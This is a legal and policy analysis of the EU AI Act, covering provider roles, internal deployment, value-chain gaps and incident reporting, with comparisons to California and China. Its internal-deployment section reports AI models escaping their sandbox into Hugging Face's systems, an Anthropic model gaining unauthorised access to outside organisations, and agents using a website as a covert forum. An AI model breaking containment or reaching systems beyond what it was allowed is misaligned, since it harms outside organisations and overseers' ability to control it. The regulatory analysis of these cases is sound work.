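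High-risk uses are easier to separate from other uses in lending. A system that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, while one that only analyses companies' balance sheets is not. A supplier can sell an assistant to a bank's corporate lending team and exclude personal loans without losing much of what that team wants. Excluding hiring from a product for human resources departments would cost the supplier far more in sales.

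### Adding a human reviewer

Under the European Commission's draft, a supplier cannot avoid high-risk status by having a person make every decision. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a listed use, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. For example, a vendor cannot claim that its hiring tool is exempt because the tool only suggests a score and the employer's recruiter decides whom to interview. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the supplier would have to provide for it anyway.

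Human reviewers may also see only the cases the system selects. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads the 50 applications with the highest scores. The recruiter has approved everyone who gets an interview, but nobody has read the other 950 applications. The Commission gives a similar example of a background-check system whose "high risk" label may exclude applicants before a caseworker opens their files. In recruitment, the Commission considers it enough that a system appreciably influences the decision.

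Article 6(3) still exempts some systems with minor tasks. A system for a listed use is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions, which the Commission wants to interpret narrowly:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | What could qualify in hiring | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Finding duplicate applications | Labelling applications as more or less useful |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a recruiter's completed report | Proposing a substantially different result |
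| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking whether completed decisions followed earlier practice, for a person to review | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| A preparatory task | Sorting degrees into standard categories | Recommending whom to shortlist |

The reviewer's role can matter here, but only as evidence that the system's task is minor.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. The vendor's tool profiles applicants by scoring them on their CVs, so it is high-risk however closely the recruiter checks the scores.

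A small change in a product's functions can determine whether it is exempt. The Commission would exempt a system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen. The exemption no longer applies if the system chooses the qualifications itself, because those qualifications affect who can get the job.

A vendor can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting its product into modules. It might sell one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with the job description and a third that sorts the results, and describe each as preparatory. The Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences decisions about applicants. It applies the same approach to AI agents that carry out linked actions.

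The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in the EU database. According to the European Parliament and Council, the July amendments simplified registration but kept both duties. If a national authority finds that a provider misclassified its system to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider.

If a provider claims the exemption by mistake, the employer is also released from the high-risk duties of deployers, including the duty to tell job applicants about the system. The European Commission encourages customers to check the database before they buy, but applicants would have little reason to look there.

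### Health chatbots

Suppliers of health chatbots often state that their product is "not for diagnosis or treatment". This wording matters because the EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on intended purpose. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. General software does not become a medical device just because a doctor uses it. As under the AI Act, the intended purpose depends on the manufacturer's promotional material as well as its instructions.

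An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk under the AI Act if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. Most software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment needs one. A supplier whose disclaimer succeeds therefore avoids both the medical-device rules and, from August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk rules.

OpenAI used such a disclaimer when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The company said the service was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Users could connect their medical records and ask about test results. At launch, OpenAI did not offer the service in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

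A European authority would have to compare the disclaimer with what the supplier invites people to do. Explaining what a cholesterol test measures is general information. If a chatbot reads a user's own results and tells them which illness they probably have, its purpose is hard to describe as anything but medical. Much use falls between these two, such as when a user asks whether a result is worth a visit to the doctor. The May draft would not settle such a case, because medical-device law defines what a medical device is, but the Commission's general point about disclaimers that conflict with marketing would still apply under the AI Act.

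US law also starts from intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on two exceptions in January 2026. One is its wellness policy, which covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claims about disease. The revision extended the policy to some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, provided the supplier does not market them for diagnosis or treatment.

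The other exception, for clinical decision support, covers certain software that gives recommendations to health professionals. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. Under its earlier guidance, the FDA expected such software to offer several options. Since January it has been willing not to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

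Having a human reviewer can therefore exempt a product from the rules in American medicine, but under the EU draft it does not exempt a hiring tool that scores applicants. The US exception requires that the reviewer be able to check the reasoning, which many usage policies do not. The exception does not cover chatbots that advise patients directly. Their suppliers have to rely on the wellness policy or argue that they intend no medical use, even though patients are less able than doctors to notice a wrong answer.

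### The case for leaving the duties with the customer

A supplier can't test a general assistant for every use. The AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, from border control to exams, and each needs different data and a different definition of error. Even within hiring, a test on applications for nursing jobs in Cork would show little about how the assistant ranks welders in Gdańsk. The employer knows the job and the applicants, and can see whom it rejects. DLA Piper reads the May draft as largely confirming that the company directing a high-risk use should carry the burden.

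Presuming that broad products are high-risk could also be wasteful. If one customer in a hundred uses an assistant for hiring, the other 99 would help pay for a conformity assessment they don't need. The supplier may exclude hiring instead, and an honest exclusion has some value because it warns employers that nobody has tested the product for that use.

The argument supports giving duties to the customer, but not letting the supplier withhold help. A safe hiring system needs both the employer's knowledge of its applicants and the vendor's knowledge of how the assistant fails. Article 25 draws on both by default, since its first paragraph makes the employer the provider and its second requires the vendor to cooperate. The exemption for excluded uses removes the requirement that the vendor cooperate.

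The exemption is easier to defend when the supplier enforces its exclusion. A vendor that hosts its own assistant could train it to refuse requests to rank applicants or, where privacy law allows, contact business customers that upload CVs in bulk. Its customers would then rarely become providers by accident. But the Act only requires the vendor to specify the exclusion clearly, so a vendor that knowingly keeps selling to an employer that ranks applicants owes that employer no more help than a vendor that is unaware of the use. Courts may be stricter, since a US judge has let a discrimination claim proceed against a hiring-software vendor as its customers' agent.

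## Do any duties attach to a model used only inside the company?

A model used only inside the company that trained it may have no provider under the EU AI Act, and then nobody has a provider's duties for it. For general-purpose models, most of those duties start when a company places the model on the EU market, and a lab that uses its model only in-house can argue that it never did so. The Act also exempts some research and testing. Lawyers disagree about how much in-house use this leaves outside the law, and incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 may soon force the European Commission to take a position.

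Internal deployment, the use of a model only within the company that made it, can last a few months or the model's whole life. Employees may use the model to draft contracts or write software, and labs also use their strongest models to help build the next ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that in-house models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones. A lab may give its researchers a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and let it read the company's code or start training runs.

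### Why an in-house model may have no provider

The gap exists because the Act treats models and systems differently. A company can become the provider of a system without selling it, by putting it into service for its own use in the EU. For a general-purpose model, the Act mentions only placing on the market. Suppose the lab in the hiring case builds a tool to rank job applicants at its own Dublin office. The lab is the provider of that tool, but whether it is also the provider of the model inside depends on what "placing on the market" means.

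Two exemptions add to the doubt. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. A lab that checks a new model for hacking skills before release would rely on this exemption. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. A lab that trains a small model just to study how deception arises in AI would rely on this second exemption, and could keep using the model for years.

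### The arguments for covering in-house use

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, set out the legal arguments on both sides. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and concluded that the Act covers most internal deployment, while accepting that the question is open. Three of the arguments concern systems:

- A lab that makes a system available to its own staff in the EU puts it into service there.
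- A lab whose EU staff use a system is its deployer, wherever the lab built it.
- A lab that runs a system abroad and sends the results to its EU staff is covered because they use the system's output in the EU.

All three require some link to Europe, so none would cover a lab whose staff, computers and results all stayed in California. They also achieve little on their own, because the Act has few duties for ordinary systems such as coding assistants. The duties to evaluate a powerful model and reduce its dangers fall on the model's provider.

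Pistillo considers a broad reading of "placing on the market" that would cover a model used only inside the company. Supply in the course of a commercial activity is enough, and the Commission's general guide to EU product rules describes such activity as providing goods in a business-related context, which could include a company's own offices. The Commission seems to accept at least part of this reading, since its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" among the examples of placing on the market.

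Pistillo has doubts about the broad reading, because few people would say a company had marketed something by giving it to its own staff. The reading would also leave almost no difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which the Act uses as separate terms.

Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. According to the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model is of little use to a lab's staff without an interface, and one that helps with research also needs tools and access to data. Together, these additions make it a system. On this argument, almost any useful in-house deployment brings the model under the Act.

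The same passage of the preamble says the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If a court followed all of this, the results at the lab's Dublin office would be roughly as follows.

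| In-house use | Likely treatment of the model |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for the lab's own jobs | Covered, because the use affects people's rights |
| Writing code for the lab's commercial chatbot | Covered if the work is essential to the chatbot |
| Summarising staff meetings | Not covered, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Studying deception in a small model built only for that study | Exempt as scientific research |
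| Testing an unreleased model for hacking skills | Exempt as testing, until the lab puts the model to use |

A lab could still object that the argument relies on the preamble, which can help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. The articles apply the Act to general-purpose models only once a company has placed them on the market. "Relevant obligations" could also mean only the obligations that start at that point. Pistillo answers that this reading would produce an odd result, because the Act would cover weaker in-house systems but not the general-purpose models that could do the most damage.

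### Where research ends and use begins

As written, the exemption for scientific research covers only a model that the company developed specifically for research and whose sole purpose is research. A general-purpose model that a lab also sells, or also uses to answer customers' emails, does not qualify. Yew and colleagues' concern that companies could treat product work as research applies mainly to a model built only to automate AI research.

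The preamble distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the company puts the model into service or places it on the market. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo turns to the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. There, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. Pistillo draws two tests from this, based on the work's scale and purpose. By these tests, training a small model to display a particular fault would count as scientific research, while work to make a lab's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

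Neither scale nor purpose works well as a test of whether AI work is scientific research. Pistillo concedes that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and clearly scientific, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Purpose is just as hard to judge because a lab can publish a new training method and then use it in its next product. The exemption is therefore least clear for models that help to build their successors. Safety researchers worry about this use because the lab may lose the ability to understand or control the result.

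In theory, the testing exemption has a clearer end, because it stops when the company first puts the model into service, including for its own use. In practice, testing and use can overlap. Suppose engineers start writing software with a new model on Monday, and on Thursday a safety team tests whether it can break into other computers. On Pistillo's reading, the exemption ended on Monday, but the lab could reply that the engineers were only trying the model out.

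### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion was driven mainly by a model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* calls an "internal-only research model".

OpenAI had at first referred to a "pre-release model", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If the two phrases describe the same model, the difference matters because testing a model before release fits Article 2(8) closely. If a company never means to release a model, the exemption depends on whether the company has already put it to use in-house. If OpenAI's staff were using the research model for other work, it would fall under the Act by Pistillo's argument. If they were only studying it, the exemption may still have applied. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be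 Bound by It*, used the incident to argue that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

The Commission may not need to settle this, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's product models, was also involved. If OpenAI was already supplying Sol in the EU, the company had duties for Sol whatever the status of the research model, and the exemption for testing before release no longer covered Sol. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk lasts throughout a model's life, and under the EU's code of practice this includes development work before release.

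OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents. Filing the report does not commit OpenAI to the view that it was required, since a company may report as a precaution.

OpenAI filed no formal report on two other episodes, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. One, in May, involved its agents and the software registry RubyGems. In the other, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims of attempted hacking. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but leaves some doubt about how serious they must be, and Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.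 These reports go to the AI Office, not to the vendors that build on a lab's models.

### The Commission's requests and planned investigations

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the fines for refusing such a request also apply to incomplete or misleading answers.

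Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, including whether labs run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of the Commission's inquiries. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report.

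By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc says the Commission sent its requests in October, so they may be separate from the August requests. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

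Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could argue this more easily if it relied on the duties both labs have for models they already sell in Europe. It could then win without deciding whether in-house use counts as placing a model on the market, and the status of a lab that sells nothing in the EU would remain unsettled.

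The Commission could also have trouble imposing fines for the Hugging Face incident, because its power to do so began only on 2 August 2026, after the incident. It could probably punish a weakness in a lab's risk assessment more easily if the weakness continued past that date.

### What California asks about internal use

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a large enough model, even if it never releases the model. A large frontier developer must publish a framework, which has to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its frontier models. It must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every quarter.

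The law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, according to KQED. It requires notifying the state of a critical safety incident only if the incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. If a report had been required, it would have gone to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED it was still strong but the work was not finished.

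| Duty | Did it apply to OpenAI's research model? |
|---|---|
| EU: evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk | Disputed; depends on whether the model was on the market and the exemptions |
| EU: report serious incidents | Bastians and Herbosch say yes for this incident, and OpenAI reported it |
| California: cover internal use in the published framework | Yes, if training took more than 10^26 operations |
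| California: send the state summaries of internal-use risks | Yes, on the same condition |
| California: publish a report on a new model at release | No, because OpenAI had not released it |
| California: report a critical safety incident within 15 days | No, according to KQED |

### Gaps that remain when a law covers internal use

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found gaps in all four, including the two state laws, which expressly mention internal use. Both state laws impose some duties on developers that use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. A lab could let 50 engineers use a model every day and argue that this was still a trial. The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its main enforcement provisions would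 not apply to a model that stayed in-house.

In-house models also change more often than the law provides for. A company that sells a model has a reason to release stable versions, because customers build products on them, but a company can change an in-house model at any time. A model retrained every night would change about 90 times between two quarterly summaries. Neither state law specifies which changes require an earlier update. The EU's code of practice requires a new assessment after a significant change in capabilities, but Kwon and Casper note that the company decides what is significant.

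The hardest gap to close is a lack of information. When a company sells a model, users, competitors and outside researchers can find its faults, but they can't examine a model kept in-house. California protects certain employees who report dangers, but neither state has an independent way to check a developer's summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial results before they can sell a drug.

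The recent incidents support this concern. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, made the RubyGems case public. In both cases, people outside the lab could see that something had happened. If a model had broken through controls but stayed within the lab's own network, regulators would have depended on the lab to tell them. KQED also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none, or they may have had some and not disclosed them.

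### Why labs keep models in-house

Labs have strong commercial and safety reasons to keep some models internal, so the gap in the law does not show that they withhold models to avoid regulation. A model that speeds up a lab's own research may be worth more as an advantage over competitors than as a product. Other models are too unfinished or too dangerous to sell. Researchers also need versions without the usual safeguards to find out what a model can do, and it is safer to keep those versions inside the company than to sell them.

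Developers were also keeping models in-house before the AI Act became law. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release in March 2023, which was more than a year before the Act entered into force. Developers would also gain little by avoiding the Act. The Future Society estimates that compliance would cost far less than a lab could expect to earn from selling its best model. OpenAI and Anthropic already have providers' duties for the models they sell in Europe, so they would still be providers if they kept another model in-house.

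A strict rule on internal use could make releases less safe. If a lab had to meet every release duty before its own staff could try a model, it would have less reason to spend six months testing the model in-house before release. California's approach reduces that risk by requiring developers to assess and report the dangers of internal use without treating that use as a release.

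## Which companies and what information do the role lists leave out?

The AI Act's main roles cover companies that make models, turn them into systems or use those systems at work. Many products also depend on companies that do none of these things, such as platforms that host other firms' models. The Act also leaves gaps in what companies must tell each other. For example, a lab that learns of a serious fault in its model has no express duty to warn the vendors that build on it.

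These gaps exist even when nobody tries to exploit them. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, trace them to the late addition of rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added these rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and gave little detail on how model makers should deal with everyone else.

### Cloud platforms and model hubs

Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure host other companies' models. In late 2025, Azure's catalogue held more than 1,700 of them. These platforms can log customers' prompts, filter what passes through their servers, and cut customers off. A hub such as Hugging Face mainly stores models for download. It has a record of who published a model and can remove the model, but it cannot monitor what people do with their copies.

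Meyers and colleagues consider three roles for platforms that host AI models. A platform that mostly offers models is hard to class as a distributor, because that role exists only for systems. It also makes little sense to treat the platform as the provider of every model it hosts, since most of those models are also available elsewhere and the platform could hardly document training that another company carried out.

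The third possibility, that the platform is a supplier that needs a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(4), is more plausible. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) treats a cloud platform as an intermediary supplier of this kind. The platform would then have to give the hiring vendor some information and technical access, although it would have none of the Act's named roles. It would have no similar duty to the maker of a homework helper, because a homework helper is not high-risk.

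Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind the 2025 paper, and both run platforms that new duties would affect. CERRE, the think tank that published it, says its research is independent and its supporters are not responsible for the content. The paper criticises the Act for overlooking platforms, so it does not simply favour its supporters. It points out that platforms could pass on warnings about faults and updates. A platform knows which of its customers use a particular model, but the model's maker may not.

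The European Commission has also left hosting services without duties under the Act's disclosure rules. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), they do not have to preserve the marks that identify AI-generated content, but the Commission strongly encourages them to.

### Services that choose between models

Some services, called routers, send each query to whichever of several models seems cheapest or most suitable. The company operating a router sees every prompt and which model answered it, while each lab sees only the queries that reach its own model.

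The router's role depends on what it sells. If it offers a chatbot under its own name, it is the provider of a system. That system can serve many purposes, so under the Act it counts as a general-purpose AI system, a category that Meyers and colleagues consider underdeveloped because few rules apply to it specifically. If the router only connects other companies' software to models, it probably has no named role and is at most a supplier.

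Suppose the hiring vendor uses a router that chooses among models from five labs. One model gives an applicant's CV 71 points, and another would have given it 58. The vendor has to document how accurate its tool is, but the router could change the mix of models overnight. The vendor can avoid this by requiring a single model, if the router allows it.

The vendor also needs information from the labs. Schnurr compares two ways of getting it. In a direct arrangement, the vendor makes an agreement with every supplier. In a chain, it deals only with the router, which collects the information from the labs. If 200 vendors used this router, the direct arrangement would require 1,200 agreements, because each vendor would need one with the router and one with each of the five labs. The chain would require 205, since the router would have one agreement with each vendor and one with each lab.

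The wording of Article 25(4) fits direct agreements better, but Schnurr recommends a chain of agreements because a vendor may not know which labs are involved. However, Article 25(4) doesn't say what a lab owes a router, so the vendor would depend on the contract between those two companies. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a contract with the vendor concerning the high-risk system, so a lab that sells only through a router would owe the vendor nothing directly. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to this second project.

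### Contract developers

When a specialist builds a system to order and the client markets it, the client is the provider. Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that the specialist may have no role under the Act. However, a specialist that also markets part of the system, such as a general-purpose model, is the provider of that part.

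During development, the specialist controls much of what matters to applicants. It may choose which old applications to train the tool on, decide which groups to test it on and see the results before anyone else. After delivery, the specialist usually doesn't see how the tool performs. The client must then correct any fault, but it may have no staff who understand how the tool works.

Article 25(4) might help here too, because a specialist arguably supplies a service that the client uses in a high-risk system. The client would then have a right to a written agreement on technical help. If the system is not high-risk, the client has only the help it negotiated, and may be left with software it cannot repair if the contract ends on delivery day.

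### Why agents are hard to classify

An AI agent uses one or more models to plan a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or an e-mail account. A company that sells a finished agent under its own name is the provider of a system, but a company that only publishes software for building agents may have no role. Such a company can record and stop the actions of agents it hosts for customers, but it can't see what agents do when customers run the software themselves. If it publishes the software under a free and open-source licence, it is also exempt from Article 25(4), because the open-source exemption covers every kind of input except general-purpose models.

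Agents also bring in companies that don't know they are involved. For example, an agent checking an applicant's former employer may query a search engine, and the two are connected only during that query. A literal reading of Article 25(4) could require the search company to have a written agreement with the hiring vendor. Schnurr considers this infeasible and leaves open whether such services are exempt. Most are free to use but not open-source, so the existing open-source exemption does not cover them.

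The Act's categories of model, system and deployer fit agents poorly. For models, the main measure of danger is training compute, which is a poor guide to what an agent can do once it has access to a company's payroll. Several models working together can also behave in ways that none of them would alone.

The Act's rules for systems rely on an intended purpose, but an agent can change tasks within minutes. The employer's office agent might book meeting rooms in the morning and sort 300 CVs after lunch. Meyers and colleagues see two unattractive outcomes. The rules that apply to the agent could change with each task, or the high-risk rules could extend to its harmless tasks. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 point towards the second outcome for agents that suppliers market for any kind of work. The accuracy requirement causes another problem because it depends on having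 a correct answer to compare the agent's output with, and there is no such answer when an agent negotiates a salary.

Deployers also have more control over agents than over ordinary software. The employer decides which files its agent can open and whether the agent can send rejections without approval. These choices may affect applicants more than anything the provider does, but the Act gives most duties to the provider.

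Some of the Act's rules do work for agents. Under the Commission's disclosure guidelines, as summarised by Mishcon de Reya, providers must design agents to reveal that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If the employer's agent writes to applicants to arrange interviews, it has to identify itself as artificial and name the employer. This duty has applied since August 2026 and depends on whether the agent deals with people, so nobody has to determine the agent's purpose or training compute first.

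### How an incident report travels

Suppose the hiring tool rejects qualified women because the lab's model treats career breaks as a sign of poor performance. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes people because of their gender or ethnicity. This applies even when the employer makes the final decision, if the employer considers only applicants who passed the tool's first check.

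A single rejected applicant is unlikely to meet this test, and the employer may not see a wider pattern. If 40 employers each wrongly reject two women a month, none of them has much evidence, although together they wrongly reject 80. The vendor could find the pattern by combining its customers' data. The Act requires the vendor to monitor the tool after sale but, as Meyers and colleagues note, doesn't specify which data the employers must share.

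Once the employer does identify a serious incident, the report travels as follows:

1. The employer tells the vendor immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. It then informs any importer or distributor and the national authority. If the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the vendor's reporting duties.
2. The vendor reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it finds that the tool probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is two days if the incident is also a widespread infringement, which normally involves several countries.
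3. The vendor investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. Before it changes the tool in a way that could obscure the cause, it must inform the authorities.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It also informs the public bodies that protect fundamental rights and notifies the Commission.

These duties start with the other high-risk rules in December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

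Neither the employer nor the vendor has to tell the lab about the problem, even though the lab's model caused it. If the model has systemic risk, the lab must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Otherwise, the lab has no specific duty to record the incident or report it to anyone, even if it finds out. The Act does not expressly require the lab to warn other vendors that use the same model in either case.

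Meyers and colleagues suggest that legislators may have exempted smaller models on purpose. A lab would otherwise have to monitor its customers' products, and the companies closer to an incident are often better able to tell whether the model or the system caused it. This is a good reason not to make every lab search for incidents, but a weaker reason for a lab to stay silent about a fault it knows of, because writing to its customers would take little effort. A hasty warning could help attackers if the fault were a security weakness, but the software industry already deals with this by giving the responsible companies time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

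Other rules close part of the gap. A lab must keep its documentation for vendors up to date, so it may have to add newly discovered limitations. Qualifying open-source models are exempt from this duty. A vendor can also ask for a warning clause in its agreement under Article 25(4). Schnurr proposes that suppliers share incidents they learn about from other systems with the same component, but this would help only providers of high-risk systems.

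For other products, general EU rules on market surveillance require providers to inform the authorities if they believe their system presents a risk. If a companion chatbot built on a small model contributed to a user's death, the chatbot's provider would be the only company with a reporting duty under the Act, even if the same model ran in 50 other chatbots.

A correction to one product may also leave the underlying model unchanged. Sun and colleagues give the example of Italy's data protection authority, which blocked ChatGPT in 2023 partly because of the personal data in its model's training set. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the model may still have contained that data. Similarly, the hiring vendor could correct how its tool scores career breaks while every other vendor's tool continued to penalize them.

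### One supervisor or two

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had sole charge of most systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

The July 2026 amendments extend the rule to companies in the same undertaking, roughly the same corporate group, so a lab can't change its supervisor by moving a product into a subsidiary. The European Parliament and Council made exceptions for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for some systems from police forces, border agencies and financial institutions, but not for hiring tools. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

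| | The lab builds the hiring tool itself | A separate vendor builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of the model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Supervisor of the tool | AI Office | National authority |
| Supervisor of the employer | National authority | National authority |
| First recipient of the provider's incident report | AI Office | Authority where the incident happened |
| Written agreement between the makers of the model and the tool | Unnecessary within one company | Required |

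When one company makes both the model and the tool, the AI Office can compare the tool's incidents with the model's test results. If the companies are separate, the national authority has to notify the Commission of a serious incident before anyone can make that comparison, and the Commission may never learn of smaller faults. The integrated company also has one supervisor for both products, while a separate vendor that sells across Europe may answer to several national authorities.

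This is convenient for the integrated company, but its duties are no lighter, and it has no outside supplier to blame. The AI Office can order the company to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate with an investigation or correct a breach.

National authorities lose some control under this arrangement. If the Irish authority suspects that a lab's own hiring tool discriminates against applicants in Dublin, it has to ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office forwards incident reports to the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the applicants live. The employer must still inform its own national authority, so the Irish authority would not depend on the Office to learn of an incident in Dublin.

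Some procedures for the Office's new powers were still in draft in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Such protection could matter to a vendor that knows of a fault in a lab's model but depends on that lab for business.

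### Privacy roles and the monitoring of misuse

Stephenson Harwood compares provider and deployer with controller and processor in EU data protection law, because under both laws a company's role depends on the facts and a contract alone can't change it. A company's role under one law doesn't determine its role under the other. In the hiring case, the lab can be the provider of its model under the AI Act but only a processor of the applicants' data, because it handles that data on its customer's instructions.

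Processor status limits what the lab may do with the CVs that pass through its servers. The lab may search them for signs of misuse only if the customer's instructions allow it or the lab takes on a controller's responsibilities for that search. Large labs usually deal with this in their standard contracts, and what they can detect then depends more on how long they keep the data.

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both acted as processors for business customers and had similar retention terms for their APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses their models. OpenAI kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, but approved customers could have it keep none. Anthropic also deleted them within 30 days by default, but could keep material for up to two years if it had flagged it as a breach of its usage policy. It offered some customers an agreement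 not to store their data except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Either company may have changed these terms since.

A lab that keeps no logs can still run an automatic filter on each prompt as it arrives, but it can't connect prompts later. Someone planning a fraud might send 40 harmless-looking requests over two weeks, and a reviewer with a month of logs could recognise the plan.

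Even if the lab keeps its logs for 30 days, that is a short time for investigating the hiring tool. The employer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so the lab's logs could be deleted five months before the employer's. Schnurr adds that a vendor using a model through an API typically can't access the lab's logs. The vendor can record the prompts it sends and the answers it receives, but these records may not show whether the lab changed the model or a filter that week.

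Keeping records longer puts applicants' privacy at risk, because CVs can reveal illnesses, family circumstances and home addresses. Each extra copy gives someone another chance to steal or misuse that information. It may therefore be safer for the vendor to keep the only full record and check it for misuse. But the vendor sees only its own customers, so it could miss a fraud spread across several vendors' products.

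## Do China's rules for public services move safeguards from the model to the app?

In China, a company's main duties for generative AI start when it offers a service to the public, not when it trains a model. Labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot run services that these rules cover and also publish their model weights, so researchers can compare a regulated version of a model with an unregulated one. Most comparisons find the hosted version more restricted, but some political censorship is in the weights too. The labs seem to have added safeguards to the service without removing them all from the model.

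### Who counts as a provider

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English translation by AGORA, 2023), in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

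The Measures would probably not apply to the employer in the hiring case if it were in Shanghai and only its own recruiters used the scoring tool. They would apply if the employer put a chatbot on its website to interview applicants. It is less clear whether they would apply to the vendor, because it sells only to companies and the Measures do not define "the public".

The Measures also do not mention downloadable weights. A lab that only publishes a model does not generate content for anyone, so the exemption for development seems to cover it. An American cloud platform that runs the same model for American customers has no duties under the Measures either.

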